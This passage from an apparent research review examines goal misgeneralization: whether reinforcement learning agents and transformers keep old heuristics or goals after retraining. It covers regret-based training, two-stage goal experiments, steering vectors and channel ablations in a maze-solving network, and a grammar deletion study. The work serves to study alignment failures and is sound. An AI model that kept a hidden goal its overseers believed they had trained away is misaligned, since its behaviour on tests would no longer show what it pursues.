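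According to the study, training can leave the heuristic in place when disagreement levels are rare, because those levels have little effect on the average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of levels are disagreement levels. An agent that always follows the heuristic loses nothing on the usual levels and at most 1 on each disagreement level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 1% and training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, the final agent may be one that ignores the cheese. This argument doesn't show that such an outcome is likely, only that it is possible.

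The agent also learns nothing about the goal from about 7% of the mazes with randomly placed cheese, because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese and no behaviour earns a reward.

The proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here *π* is the agent's policy, *θ* the level and *V* the expected return. The part of the training program that selects levels, called the adversary, searches for levels with the highest regret, while the agent learns to reduce its regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, levels with cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the adversary selects more of them.

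In theory, this prevents the failures on rare levels that average return allows. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent within 0.01 of that minimum has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mix of the available levels, however rare those levels were in the original mix.

In the two-weight model, regret is proportional to the chance of a wrong turn. An ideal adversary would therefore keep choosing whichever kind of episode has more wrong turns until agreement and disagreement episodes had equally many. At that point *a* equals *b*, so the heuristic's weight is zero. Choosing levels by regret can thus eliminate the net push toward the corner even if disagreement episodes are very rare in the original mix. However, the network could still do this by cancelling the heuristic rather than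 removing it.

Adversaries are imperfect in practice, and the study compared two. The simpler one stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other also edits copies of them, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. These edits could produce many similar levels from one rare disagreement level, but they never turned an ordinary level into a disagreement level.

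Both adversaries need a value for the best possible return in a level. The researchers either estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved there or calculated it exactly with a graph algorithm.

At an α of 1% in the corner game, every regret-based method produced the right behaviour, while ordinary training did not. The editing adversary with exact regret produced the right behaviour in all three games at every α above zero, including 0.001%, or one level in 100,000.

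The weaker combinations failed once disagreement levels became too rare. When there were none, even the strongest combination had nothing to copy, but a variant whose edits could move the cheese still succeeded. The clearest failure was in the key game, where the editing adversary with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance in a level with few chests, so its best return so far is low. The estimated regret is then low too, and the adversary skips the levels the agent needs.

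Good average performance could also hide local failures. The researchers placed the cheese in 122 different positions in a single maze layout. With some methods, the trained mouse did badly when the cheese was in certain positions. An outweighed or gated heuristic could cause such failures, but so could a gap in the mouse's navigation skills.

Longer ordinary training helped a little. In the dish game with an α of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller values of α, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million. This fits the earlier calculation that rare disagreement episodes make correction very slow.

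The outcome also depended on how prominent the misleading object was. In the main version of the dish game, six input channels showed the dish's position and only one showed the cheese's. When the dish also had only one channel, ordinary training became fairly robust even at small values of α, as gradient starvation would predict. The regret-based methods did about equally well in both versions.

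All of these tests measured behaviour in levels that still contained the intended reward, so an agent could pass with much of its heuristic intact. In the two-weight model, for example, a mouse trained with 10% disagreement episodes reliably goes to the cheese when there is some, but heads for the corner 75% of the time when there is none.

### One goal, then another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on one goal and then on another, which comes much closer to sequential training. Their agents had to find a coloured shape in an 8×8 maze. The agents earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for any other step. The object and the agent started in random places, so the agents had to recognise the object rather than rely on its location. Each stage lasted 3 million PPO steps.

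Brown and Young combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) to make 12 possible goals, and trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red and black goals, which added 96 two-stage agents and brought the total to 108. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward, for a total of 298.

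The researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added a colour and two shapes that had never been goals, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. In many pairs neither object was the agent's latest goal, so these tests can reveal an attraction to the old goal when the new one isn't there to compete with it. This makes them more informative than the tests in CoinRun and the cheese mazes.

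Brown and Young summarised the agents' choices with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. The difference between two objects' scores gives the odds of choosing one over the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and about 174 points correspond to 1 point in the two-weight model. Reaching neither object counts as an option with a score of zero. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even among objects they had never had to choose between in training.

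The agents still preferred features of their old goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. To check that this was general, Brown and Young compared two-stage agents whose training differed in a single feature of the first goal, such as its colour. A feature that had appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than the same feature did in agents whose first goal had a different one in its place.

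The second stage had a different effect when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did, and its preference for red became stronger instead. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably, whereas order had no strong effect for goals without a shared feature.

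Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more in another maze experiment. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 cases. Which part of an old goal persists may therefore depend on the network and on how the objects look.

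Each agent had only one training run, so a single case such as the blue diamond could be due to chance. The averages over many pairs of goals are more reliable. The stages were also short compared with the 200 million steps in the cheese and coin experiments, so a preference that lasts through 3 million steps may still disappear with longer training.

### A model of what persists

Brown and Young also developed a method, latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of goals. It replaces the real network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and trains those numbers by policy gradient.

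An object's value *v* depends on the numbers for its colour and its shape. If it is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ and otherwise reaches nothing. Training increases

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The second term rewards randomness, and *τ* sets its strength. In training, *v* rises in proportion to $(1-\tau v)\,p(1-p)$ and stops at $v = 1/\tau$. This expression has the same form as the earlier one for a policy gradient with a bonus for random choices.

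The saliency matrix, *S*, determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. Brown and Young fitted *S*, *τ* and a common starting value to the agents' choices, using 57 fitted numbers in total for all 298 agents.

They then compared the model with versions that lacked some of the information about training. The table gives each version's prediction error, measured as the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, where zero means perfect prediction.

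| Information used | All agents | Two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents | Agents with distractors, after fitting to agents without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, in order | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Both stages, order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| None (all outcomes equally likely) | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions clearly worse, so the first goal still affected what the agents did. Ignoring the order of the stages makes them only slightly worse, which also suggests that the second stage didn't erase the first goal. If it had, the agents' behavior would depend heavily on which goal came last. The first column somewhat understates how much order matters, because it includes agents trained in only one stage.

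The model also shows what this persistence depends on. As a simple example, let *S* be the identity matrix, so that the agent learns all features equally fast and independently. Let *τ* be 0.5 and all starting values be zero, and suppose the two goals share no features. In the first stage, the value of the old goal rises to 1/0.5 = 2.

If the old object is absent from the second stage, training changes only the numbers for the new object's colour and shape. The new object's value rises to 2, the same as the old object's, which doesn't change. The agent has learned both tasks equally well and has no preference between the two objects.

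The result is different if the old object is present in the second stage but earns nothing. The agent now has three options: the new object, the old object or neither. Each time it might choose the old object, training lowers that object's value. The two values change together according to

$$\frac{dv_{\text{new}}}{dv_{\text{old}}} = -\frac{1-p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}} = -\left(1+e^{-v_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

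If $v_{\text{new}}$ starts at 0 and $v_{\text{old}}$ at 2, then $v_{\text{new}} = 1.865 - v_{\text{old}} + e^{-v_{\text{old}}}$ during training. Training stops when the agent chooses the new object with 88% probability, which requires $v_{\text{new}} = 2+\ln(1+e^{v_{\text{old}}})$. Both equations hold when $v_{\text{old}}$ is about 0.07 and $v_{\text{new}}$ is about 2.73.

| After the second stage | Old object was absent | Old object was present but unrewarded |
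|---|---|---|
| Value of old object | 2 | 0.07 |
| Value of new object | 2 | 2.73 |
| Test with both objects | 47% new, 47% old, 6% neither | 88% new, 6% old, 6% neither |
| Test with old object only | Reaches it 88% of the time | Reaches it 52% of the time |

In this example, an object that was never a goal has a value of zero, and the agent reaches it 50% of the time. An old goal that was present but unrewarded therefore ends up almost like an object the agent never learned to pursue. This result depends little on *τ*. For *τ* between 0.25 and 1, the old goal's value ends between about −0.02 and 0.12.

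A shared feature can even strengthen the old goal. Suppose the same model agent learns to find a red diamond and then a red cross. After the first stage, red and diamond are each worth 1, so the red cross starts the second stage at 1. Training raises it to 2 by adding 0.5 each to red and cross. Red ends at 1.5, diamond at 1 and cross at 0.5. The red diamond is then worth 2.5 and the red cross 2, so the agent prefers its old goal to the new one. Brown and Young's agents changed in the same directions, with a stronger preference for red and a weak one for crosses, though the sizes of the changes also depend on *S*.

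### Was the old goal ever tested?

Brown and Young measured the persistence of old goals in agents trained without distractors. The old goal was missing from the second stage, so these agents had no disagreement episodes in which they had to choose between it and the new goal. Their preferences show that a tendency can survive disuse, but not that it can survive repeated failure. This distinction also matters in research on animals, where extinction means presenting the old cue without its reward.

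The mouse's situation is closer to the case where the old object is present, because every maze has a top-right corner. A mouse retrained with cheese in random places will often go to the corner and find no cheese there. The persistence that Brown and Young found is therefore weak evidence that the corner heuristic would survive such retraining.

Comparing two groups of Brown and Young's agents with distractors could in principle settle whether an unrewarded old goal loses its value: those whose old goal was the distractor in the second stage, and those whose old goal was absent. Brown and Young don't single out these groups. The closest evidence is in the last column of their table of errors. The model, fitted only to agents without distractors, predicted agents with distractors well, and much better than the version that ignored the first stage. This supports how the model treats unrewarded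 objects in general, but it doesn't test the predicted drop from 2 to 0.07.

Real agents might also differ from the model here. In the model, an agent that chooses the old object loses the reward, but a real agent could touch that object and then go on to its goal, losing only the points deducted for the extra steps. A detour of ten steps each way would still take away 2 points, twice the reward for reaching the goal. In the mazes of Langosco and colleagues, by the earlier calculation, it would take away only about 2% of the reward.

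### Early training and later learning

Brown and Young relate their findings to earlier work on how a network's first experiences affect what it learns later. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin and colleagues described the primacy bias, the outsized influence of early training data on deep reinforcement learning agents. Brown and Young also relate their findings to loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to adapt as training goes on.

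These effects could explain why an agent learns a new goal poorly, but an old goal can persist without them. Brown and Young's two-stage agents often did worse when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, so they could still learn. In the worked example, the new goal reaches its full value while the old one stays at 2. The weak preference for crosses does not require a loss of plasticity either. The model agent learns little about crosses because its existing preference for red already brings it to the red cross much of the time.

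The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the network has become less able to learn, restoring that ability should help it acquire the new goal. But if the old goal persists because nothing in the second stage discouraged it, a more adaptable network would keep it too. The agent would need episodes in which the old goal is available but pursuing it doesn't increase reward.

Even training agents on such episodes wouldn't fully settle whether the old heuristic is removed or only outweighed. Suppose a real agent behaved just as the model predicts and gave its old goal a value of 0.07. Its network might no longer respond to the old object, or it might still compute a push of 2 points toward the object and another of 1.93 points away from it. The agent would make the same choices with all 276 pairs of objects either way.

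## Looking inside the maze agent

Telling such networks apart requires looking at their activations. Mini and colleagues did this for a maze-solving mouse and found a pull toward the cheese and a pull toward the top-right corner in the same network. Both pulls come from the mouse's original training, because nobody had retrained it before they studied it, so the result is not evidence that an old goal survived retraining.

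### A single phase of training

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks from scratch, each for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. For network *n*, they placed the cheese in a random free square within the top-right *n*×*n* squares of the maze. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the *n* = 5 network. They did not train it further, and they moved the cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares only to test the network.

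Their wording may have contributed to the misreading. They call the corner the "historical" location of the cheese, which could suggest that the cheese moved partway through training, but they only meant to contrast training with testing.

Because the cheese was always near the corner, heading up and right helped the mouse throughout training. In a follow-up post, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, who both worked on the study, add that the decision squares in training mazes were almost always inside the 5×5 region, so the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner only over the last few squares.

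Training thus rewarded both tendencies and did little to discourage the pull toward the corner. Their coexistence doesn't show that a corner heuristic can survive decorrelating training. To find that out, researchers would have to retrain this network with cheese placed anywhere in the maze, measure both pulls again, and compare them with the existing results.

### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues first investigated what determines the mouse's choice. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes, then discarded those that had no decision square or had cheese in the 5×5 region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be correct at that same rate.

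They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. Using only three distances, it correctly predicted 82.4% of outcomes in mazes not used for the fitting.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
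| Straight line from decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner or the decision square. The improvement over 71.4% also means that the choice depended on the maze, not just on chance.

A regression can't show which distances influence the mouse, particularly since the two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886. Peli and Alex therefore edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the mouse reliably became less likely to take the first step toward the cheese. They measured the first step because a longer path gives the mouse more chances to go wrong later, which could lower its success rate even if its choice stayed the same.

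The evidence is weaker for the straight-line distance from the decision square. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out didn't reduce accuracy. This matters because the main behavioural argument against a simple planner relies on this distance. If an agent gave the cheese and the corner fixed values and discounted both by travel time, its choice would depend on the number of steps to each, not the straight-line distance.

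Peli and Alex instead favour a description in which several heuristics influence the mouse's actions, each more strongly in some situations than in others. But they also describe a simpler agent that might explain the two stronger effects. This agent gains value at every step for being near the corner and a fixed amount for standing on the cheese. It discounts the future and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. The mouse's choices alone therefore don't show that it has two separate mechanisms.

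The pull toward the corner is more than a habit of moving up. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, though they don't state which one. In a maze without cheese, the network moved up with a probability above 80%. But at a junction where it could go up and the way to the corner led left, it chose left with a probability of 96%.

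They also considered whether the mouse uses the corner as a stop on its way to the cheese. When they put the mouse in the corner, far from the cheese, the mouse had less than a 10% chance of moving left, toward the cheese, and about a 51% chance of moving down. This counts against the idea, but each of these tests used a single maze.

Saying that the mouse goes to the corner is also a simplification. Mini and colleagues found mazes in which it went to neither the cheese nor the corner, and others in which it went up and right but settled well short of the top.

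### Channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 with positive activations wherever the cheese was, including places where it had never been in training. Retraining with cheese placed anywhere would therefore start from a network that already detects cheese, as the two-weight model assumes.

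To test whether the mouse uses these channels, the researchers ran the network on a second maze and copied the 11 channels' activations from that run into its run on the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the mouse should behave the same when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and act as though the cheese had moved when it is elsewhere in the second.

They tried this in 200 mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases with cheese elsewhere, compared with 11% in the control, where the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry something else that affects its actions.

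The contrast was smaller when averaged over every free square in 30 mazes. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the second maze had cheese in a random place and by 0.88% when it had cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The averages may be low because at most squares the mouse doesn't have to choose between the cheese and the corner.

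Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by changing one activation in channel 55, where the cheese normally produces a value of about 0.6. When they set that activation to 5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they used the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path to the target:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

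Here *t* is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct action at step *i*. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, *P* averaged 0.647 over all target squares with channel 55 edited and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. A mouse that took each correct step with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step path without a mistake less than 3% of the time, so these averages are not the chances of reaching the target.

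Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Disabling only these 11 channels would not remove the pull toward the cheese, and the same problem could arise with the pull toward the corner.

The edits worked less well for targets far from the route between the starting square and the top-right corner, but they made the mouse more likely to reach targets at every distance. This pattern could have arisen because the false cheese signal was added to a corner pull that was still active, or because the later layers responded less to cheese in places where it had never been during training.

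### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse with differences between activations. Let $A(m, c, s)$ stand for all the activations in the same layer when the maze has layout *m*, the cheese is at *c* and the mouse is at *s*. With $s_0$ for the starting square and $\varnothing$ for no cheese, the cheese vector is

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, c, s_0) - A(m, \varnothing, s_0)$$

As the mouse moves through the maze, the researchers replace the layer's activations with

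$$A'(m, c, s) = A(m, c, s) + \alpha\, v_{\text{cheese}}$$

and let the later layers continue as usual. An α of −1 subtracts the vector and an α of 1 adds it. At the starting square, subtraction gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. At other squares the result isn't guaranteed, because the vector comes from a different mouse position.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector reduced the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse usually took the route to the corner instead. Random changes of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect wasn't just general disruption.

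If cheese and corner were the only options and their pushes added up as in the two-weight model, the medians would correspond to roughly 4.9 points for the cheese and 3.5 for the corner. On this estimate, the corner push is substantial but outweighed at a typical decision square. A gate that blocks the corner push whenever cheese is visible would give the same medians. However, Peli and Alex had the impression that distance affects the choice smoothly, which fits outweighing better than a gate.

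Subtracting the vector seems to hide the cheese at one location. In many mazes, the mouse moved as it did when the researchers removed the cheese from the image, though in a few it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Adding the vector didn't make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, perhaps because the network already detected the cheese.

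### The top-right vector

Turner looked for a similar vector for the corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly attracted to the top right when it could reach the very last square there. Turner therefore opened a path to that square and subtracted the activations for the original maze:

$$v_{\text{top-right}} = A(m', c, s_0) - A(m, c, s_0)$$

Here *m′* is the maze with the added path. The main text of Mini and colleagues' paper reverses the subtraction, but their appendix and Turner's post both describe the order used here.

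Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, and in some mazes it brought a mouse that had stopped short all the way there. Subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go. The two vectors thus have opposite asymmetries:

| Vector | When added | When subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Mouse no more likely to go to the cheese | Mouse much less likely to go to the cheese |
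| Top-right | Mouse more likely to go to the corner | Mouse no less likely to go to the corner |

Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects, so information about the cheese is at least partly separate from information about the corner at this point in the network.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that adding the vector raises this priority. If that were the whole explanation, subtracting the vector should lower the priority, but subtraction failed and Turner didn't know why.

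A reply to Turner's post suggests that the vector changes what the network perceives but not its goals. Suppose the mouse assigns a value of *x* + *y* to being at position (*x*, *y*) and a value of 10 to the cheese. Opening a path to the last square raises the highest *x* + *y* the mouse can reach, making the corner more attractive. The vector comes from two mazes that differ only in that path, so adding it may make the network respond as if the path were there.

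This could explain both asymmetries. Adding a signal for cheese does little if the network already detects cheese, and subtracting a signal for an open path does little if the maze has no such path. Subtraction can work in a maze that does have the path. At the starting square of *m′*, it gives $A(m', c, s_0) - v_{\text{top-right}} = A(m, c, s_0)$, so the mouse must act as it would with the path closed.

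The vector's transfer between mazes also fits the reply. Smaller mazes sit in the middle of the image, surrounded by walls, so their top-right corners are closer to the centre. When Turner added vectors from small mazes in large ones, the mouse could end up in the central part of the maze. The vector therefore seems to mark a place in the image, much as the cheese vector does, rather than push the mouse up and right in general.

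The network's design is another possible explanation for the failed subtraction. The next block of layers starts by setting negative activations to zero, so raising a negative activation above zero can have an effect even when lowering it further has none. This can't be the whole explanation, because a parallel connection carries the negative values past that step.

If the top-right vector changes what the mouse perceives, it is a poor test of whether retraining removed the heuristic. A retrained mouse that went to the corner when researchers added the vector might only be responding to an apparent opening there. And if subtracting the vector had no effect, the mouse could still have a strong tendency to head for the corner.

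### Networks trained with larger regions

The other networks were trained with cheese in regions of different sizes, so they might seem to show how the corner pull weakens as the corner becomes less informative. Mini and colleagues repeated their regression for *n* = 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each network. They left out *n* = 1 and 2 because those networks didn't go for cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares.

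The coefficient for the distance from cheese to corner was negative for all 13 networks, and it did not weaken steadily as the regions grew. It was −1.935 at *n* = 3, −1.278 at 5, −2.075 at 10 and −1.726 at 15. The weakest value was −1.212 at 11 and the strongest was −2.286 at 13.

A coefficient depends on the unit of distance, and Mini and colleagues almost certainly rescaled the distances before fitting. If −1.405 applied to each single square, the mouse would practically never reach cheese ten squares from the corner. The rescaled unit may differ from one network's sample to the next, so the coefficients don't establish that the corner pulls more strongly on network 15 than on network 5.

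The regression also includes a penalty that shrinks coefficients toward zero by an amount that depends on the data. The results can vary between samples. Network 5's coefficient for steps to the cheese was −0.577 in the large sample but −0.348 in the smaller one, while its coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square went from −0.516 to −0.745. There is only one network for each region size, so differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the coefficients' sizes.

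Even the signs of the coefficients are less certain than they look. According to the paper, none of the three main coefficients changed sign when the researchers fitted 200 random subsets of their measurements for network 5, but Peli and Alex's post reports that the coefficient for the distance between cheese and corner changed sign a few times. A likely reason is that some subsets also included the distance from the cheese to the 5×5 region, which is nearly the same measurement. A regression can then give one a large negative coefficient and the other a positive one.

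A negative sign could also have causes other than a pull toward the corner. Only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner, and large mazes are easier to get lost in. The network may also respond less to cheese in areas where it never appeared during training. Either would make cheese far from the corner harder to get, even if the mouse had no tendency to go to the corner.

In training, none of the 15 networks had cheese that could appear anywhere in a maze of any size, but network 15 came closest. The mazes have odd side lengths from 3 to 25 squares, and its cheese region covers every maze up to 15×15. In larger mazes the cheese was always toward the top right, and in a 25×25 maze the region covers only 36% of the area. If this network still has a pull toward the corner, that pull may have remained useful throughout training.

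Turner tried the cheese vector on this network and the others. Subtracting it worked in every network that detoured to reach cheese, although the result was ambiguous for network 2. This indicates that network 15 has the same kind of cheese signal, but the test doesn't measure the network's pull toward the corner.

A suitable control network would be easy to train, because the original game already places the cheese at random throughout the maze. Researchers could compare three mice in mazes without cheese: network 5, a copy of it retrained on the original game, and a mouse trained on that game from the start.

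### A channel for "go up"

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a project from a training programme called ARENA, examined network 5 closer to its output. It used two mazes that differed by one wall, so the route to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. In the last image-processing layer, the activations of channel 121 summed to 36.7 when the route led up and 1.9 when it led right.

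The author then tested the channel at decision squares in 25×25 mazes, using only cases where the sum was above 30. When the cheese was in the 5×5 region, as in training, it was almost always up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but this usually led to the corner and away from the cheese.

Channel 73 did the same for "right". When its value was high in training-like mazes, the cheese was to the right in 98% of cases. When its value was high in the other mazes, right led to the cheese in 33% of cases and to the corner in 67%, and the mouse went right 98% of the time. The last layers therefore respond to the signals in the same way in both kinds of maze, and the mistake arises earlier in the network. The author notes that the contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because decision squares in training-like mazes tend to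 be closer to the cheese.

To test whether channel 121 causes the movement, the author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. The altered mouse succeeded where the original failed in 15.7% of the mazes, and the reverse happened in 3.5%.

The experiment shows that the channel pushes the mouse up, but not why. With cheese at the bottom right, going up is usually a mistake, so weakening any "up" signal would help. Zeroing the channel in mazes with cheese at the top left would be more informative. The mouse should find the cheese almost as often as before if the channel mainly carries the pull toward the corner, but less often if it also carries the route to the cheese.

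Ablating more channels gave a less clear result. When the author zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important for the original pair of mazes, the mouse's probabilities changed considerably, but it would still have gone to the cheese. The author took this as a sign that the information is spread over many channels, but also noted that some channels never come near zero in normal use, so setting them to zero doesn't put them in a neutral state.

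In a footnote, the author offers a self-described wild guess about the cause. The mouse may have first learned to go to the corner and later to the cheese, and training may have ended when it succeeded every time, with the old goal "not fully purged". This reading comes closest to a retained heuristic.

The sequence is plausible, since Elliott and colleagues' grid-world agent went through similar phases. But going toward the corner remained a good way to start almost every route, whereas the guess assumes that training was working against the corner goal and ran out of time. Training also had a fixed length and did not stop at the first sign of success. When a member of Mini's team trained a new network the same way, its reward rose quickly to nearly the maximum and then levelled off. The pull toward the corner could therefore have lasted because it was useful, however long training continued.

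Another explanation doesn't require an old goal. The network may have learned a single signal for the way to the target, based on several clues that coincided during training, such as the cheese itself and an open route to the upper right. When the cheese is elsewhere, these clues point in different directions and the signal can be wrong. Channels 121 and 73 fit this explanation well, because one signal leads to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

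However, separate pulls could produce the same pattern. Close to the output, a network has to combine everything that favours going up, so we should expect a shared "up" channel either way. One reader of the post interpreted the pattern as several circuits that activate in different contexts, with the network adding up their outputs, and the author agreed. The steering experiments support some separation earlier in the network, since the mouse still finds its way toward the corner after the cheese vector is subtracted. The most likely arrangement may be partly separate inputs that feed shared direction signals.

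The effect of decorrelating training could depend on how separate those inputs are. If the corner has its own input, retraining could leave that input intact and outweigh or cancel it later in the network. If the network has only one signal for the target, retraining would have to correct that signal, and there might be no separate push toward the corner left to find.

Copies of network 5 saved during its original training could help decide between these explanations. If the corner goal came first, early copies should head for the top right wherever the cheese is within the 5×5 region, and moving the cheese within that region should barely affect channel 121. If the network learned a single target signal from the start, channel 121 should already respond to the cheese in the first copies that can reach the corner.

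## Controlled experiments on other networks

Retraining the maze agent would be the most direct test, but its corner heuristic is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly how the network computes it. Researchers have run similar two-phase experiments on networks whose training material they designed, so they could check afterwards how much of that material the network retained. In several of these networks, behaviour changed long before the representations behind it did.

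The experiments differ in how the second phase treats the old behaviour. The new data may contradict the behaviour, so that repeating it causes errors, or may omit it. Alternatively, the researchers may penalise it. Only training on data that contradict the old behaviour counts as decorrelating training.

### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Luo and colleagues trained their transformers on an artificial grammar that builds each sequence as a tree, starting from a single symbol at the top. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four levels there are 16 symbols, which are the tokens the network sees. In the main experiment, each level had 24 kinds of symbol, and each kind had six rules, one for each of the six interchangeable pairs that could replace it. No pair could replace two different symbols, so every sequence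 had exactly one tree.

The researchers trained the network for a million steps to predict each token from the ones before it. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training for up to ten million steps on sequences that used only the remaining rules. They added no penalty for the deleted rules and mixed in no old sequences. Leaving the rules out still discourages the network somewhat from producing them, because any probability it gives to a continuation that no longer occurs raises its loss. But the network never sees a deleted rule in its input, so the training data don't test how it interprets one.

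The researchers measured behaviour with a generation probe, in which they had the network write sequences, worked out the tree of each one and counted how often it used a deleted rule. The share started at one half and soon fell almost to zero at every level, first at the bottom of the tree and last at the top.

The representation probe measures whether the network still treats a deleted rule as equivalent to the remaining ones. The researchers took a sequence *x* and made a copy, *Rx*, in which a deleted rule with the same meaning replaced one of the original rules. They then compared the network's final activations for the two:

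$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(Rx)\big]$$

Here $\hat h$ is the *d* activations at the second-to-last token, rescaled to a common range, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many sequences. When the network treats the two rules as synonyms, *q* is close to 1, and it falls toward the value for two symbols with different meanings if the network stops doing so.

*q* stayed close to 1 after the network had nearly stopped producing deleted rules, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. Two other measurements were consistent with this. A linear probe trained to read symbols from sequences with only the remaining rules could also read them where a deleted rule appeared. When the early part of a sequence contained deleted rules, the network still predicted the ending almost as well as possible.

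The network still recognised the deleted rules, but its tendency to produce them kept weakening, and its loss on sequences made entirely of deleted rules rose throughout fine-tuning. A comparable mouse would still detect the corner but would not be pushed toward it. Its heuristic could then count as removed, even though the detector it relied on was intact.

The old behaviour also did not return when the context contained examples of it. Luo and colleagues gave the network the first half of a sequence from the original grammar, in which each rule had an even chance of being a deleted one, and let it write the second half. Within that half, the network almost always used the remaining rules. This is evidence against a gate that opens on familiar inputs, although the researchers tried only this one kind of context.

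### Why the representations change so much later

The learning rate separates the two processes. With Adam, each update moves a parameter by about the learning rate *η*. If successive updates push in the same direction, the parameter moves a distance of about *ηt* in *t* steps. If they push in random directions, it moves only about *η*√*t*. To move a distance *D*, it therefore needs

$$t \approx \frac{D}{\eta}\ \text{(consistent updates)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad t \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2\ \text{(random updates)}$$

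If *D* is a thousand times *η*, for example, consistent updates take a thousand steps and random ones take a million.

Luo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with learning rates (*η*) of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The time until behaviour changed was proportional to 1/*η* and the time until representations changed was proportional to 1/*η*², so the highest rate changed behaviour about 10 times faster than the lowest and representations about 100 times faster. This supports the researchers' explanation that the new data push the network directly away from producing deleted rules, while its representations of those rules wear away through random changes.

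They also tested this explanation with an altered loss that excluded any wrong token whose score was far enough below the highest one, so training stopped pushing against rules that the network had already suppressed. The share of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

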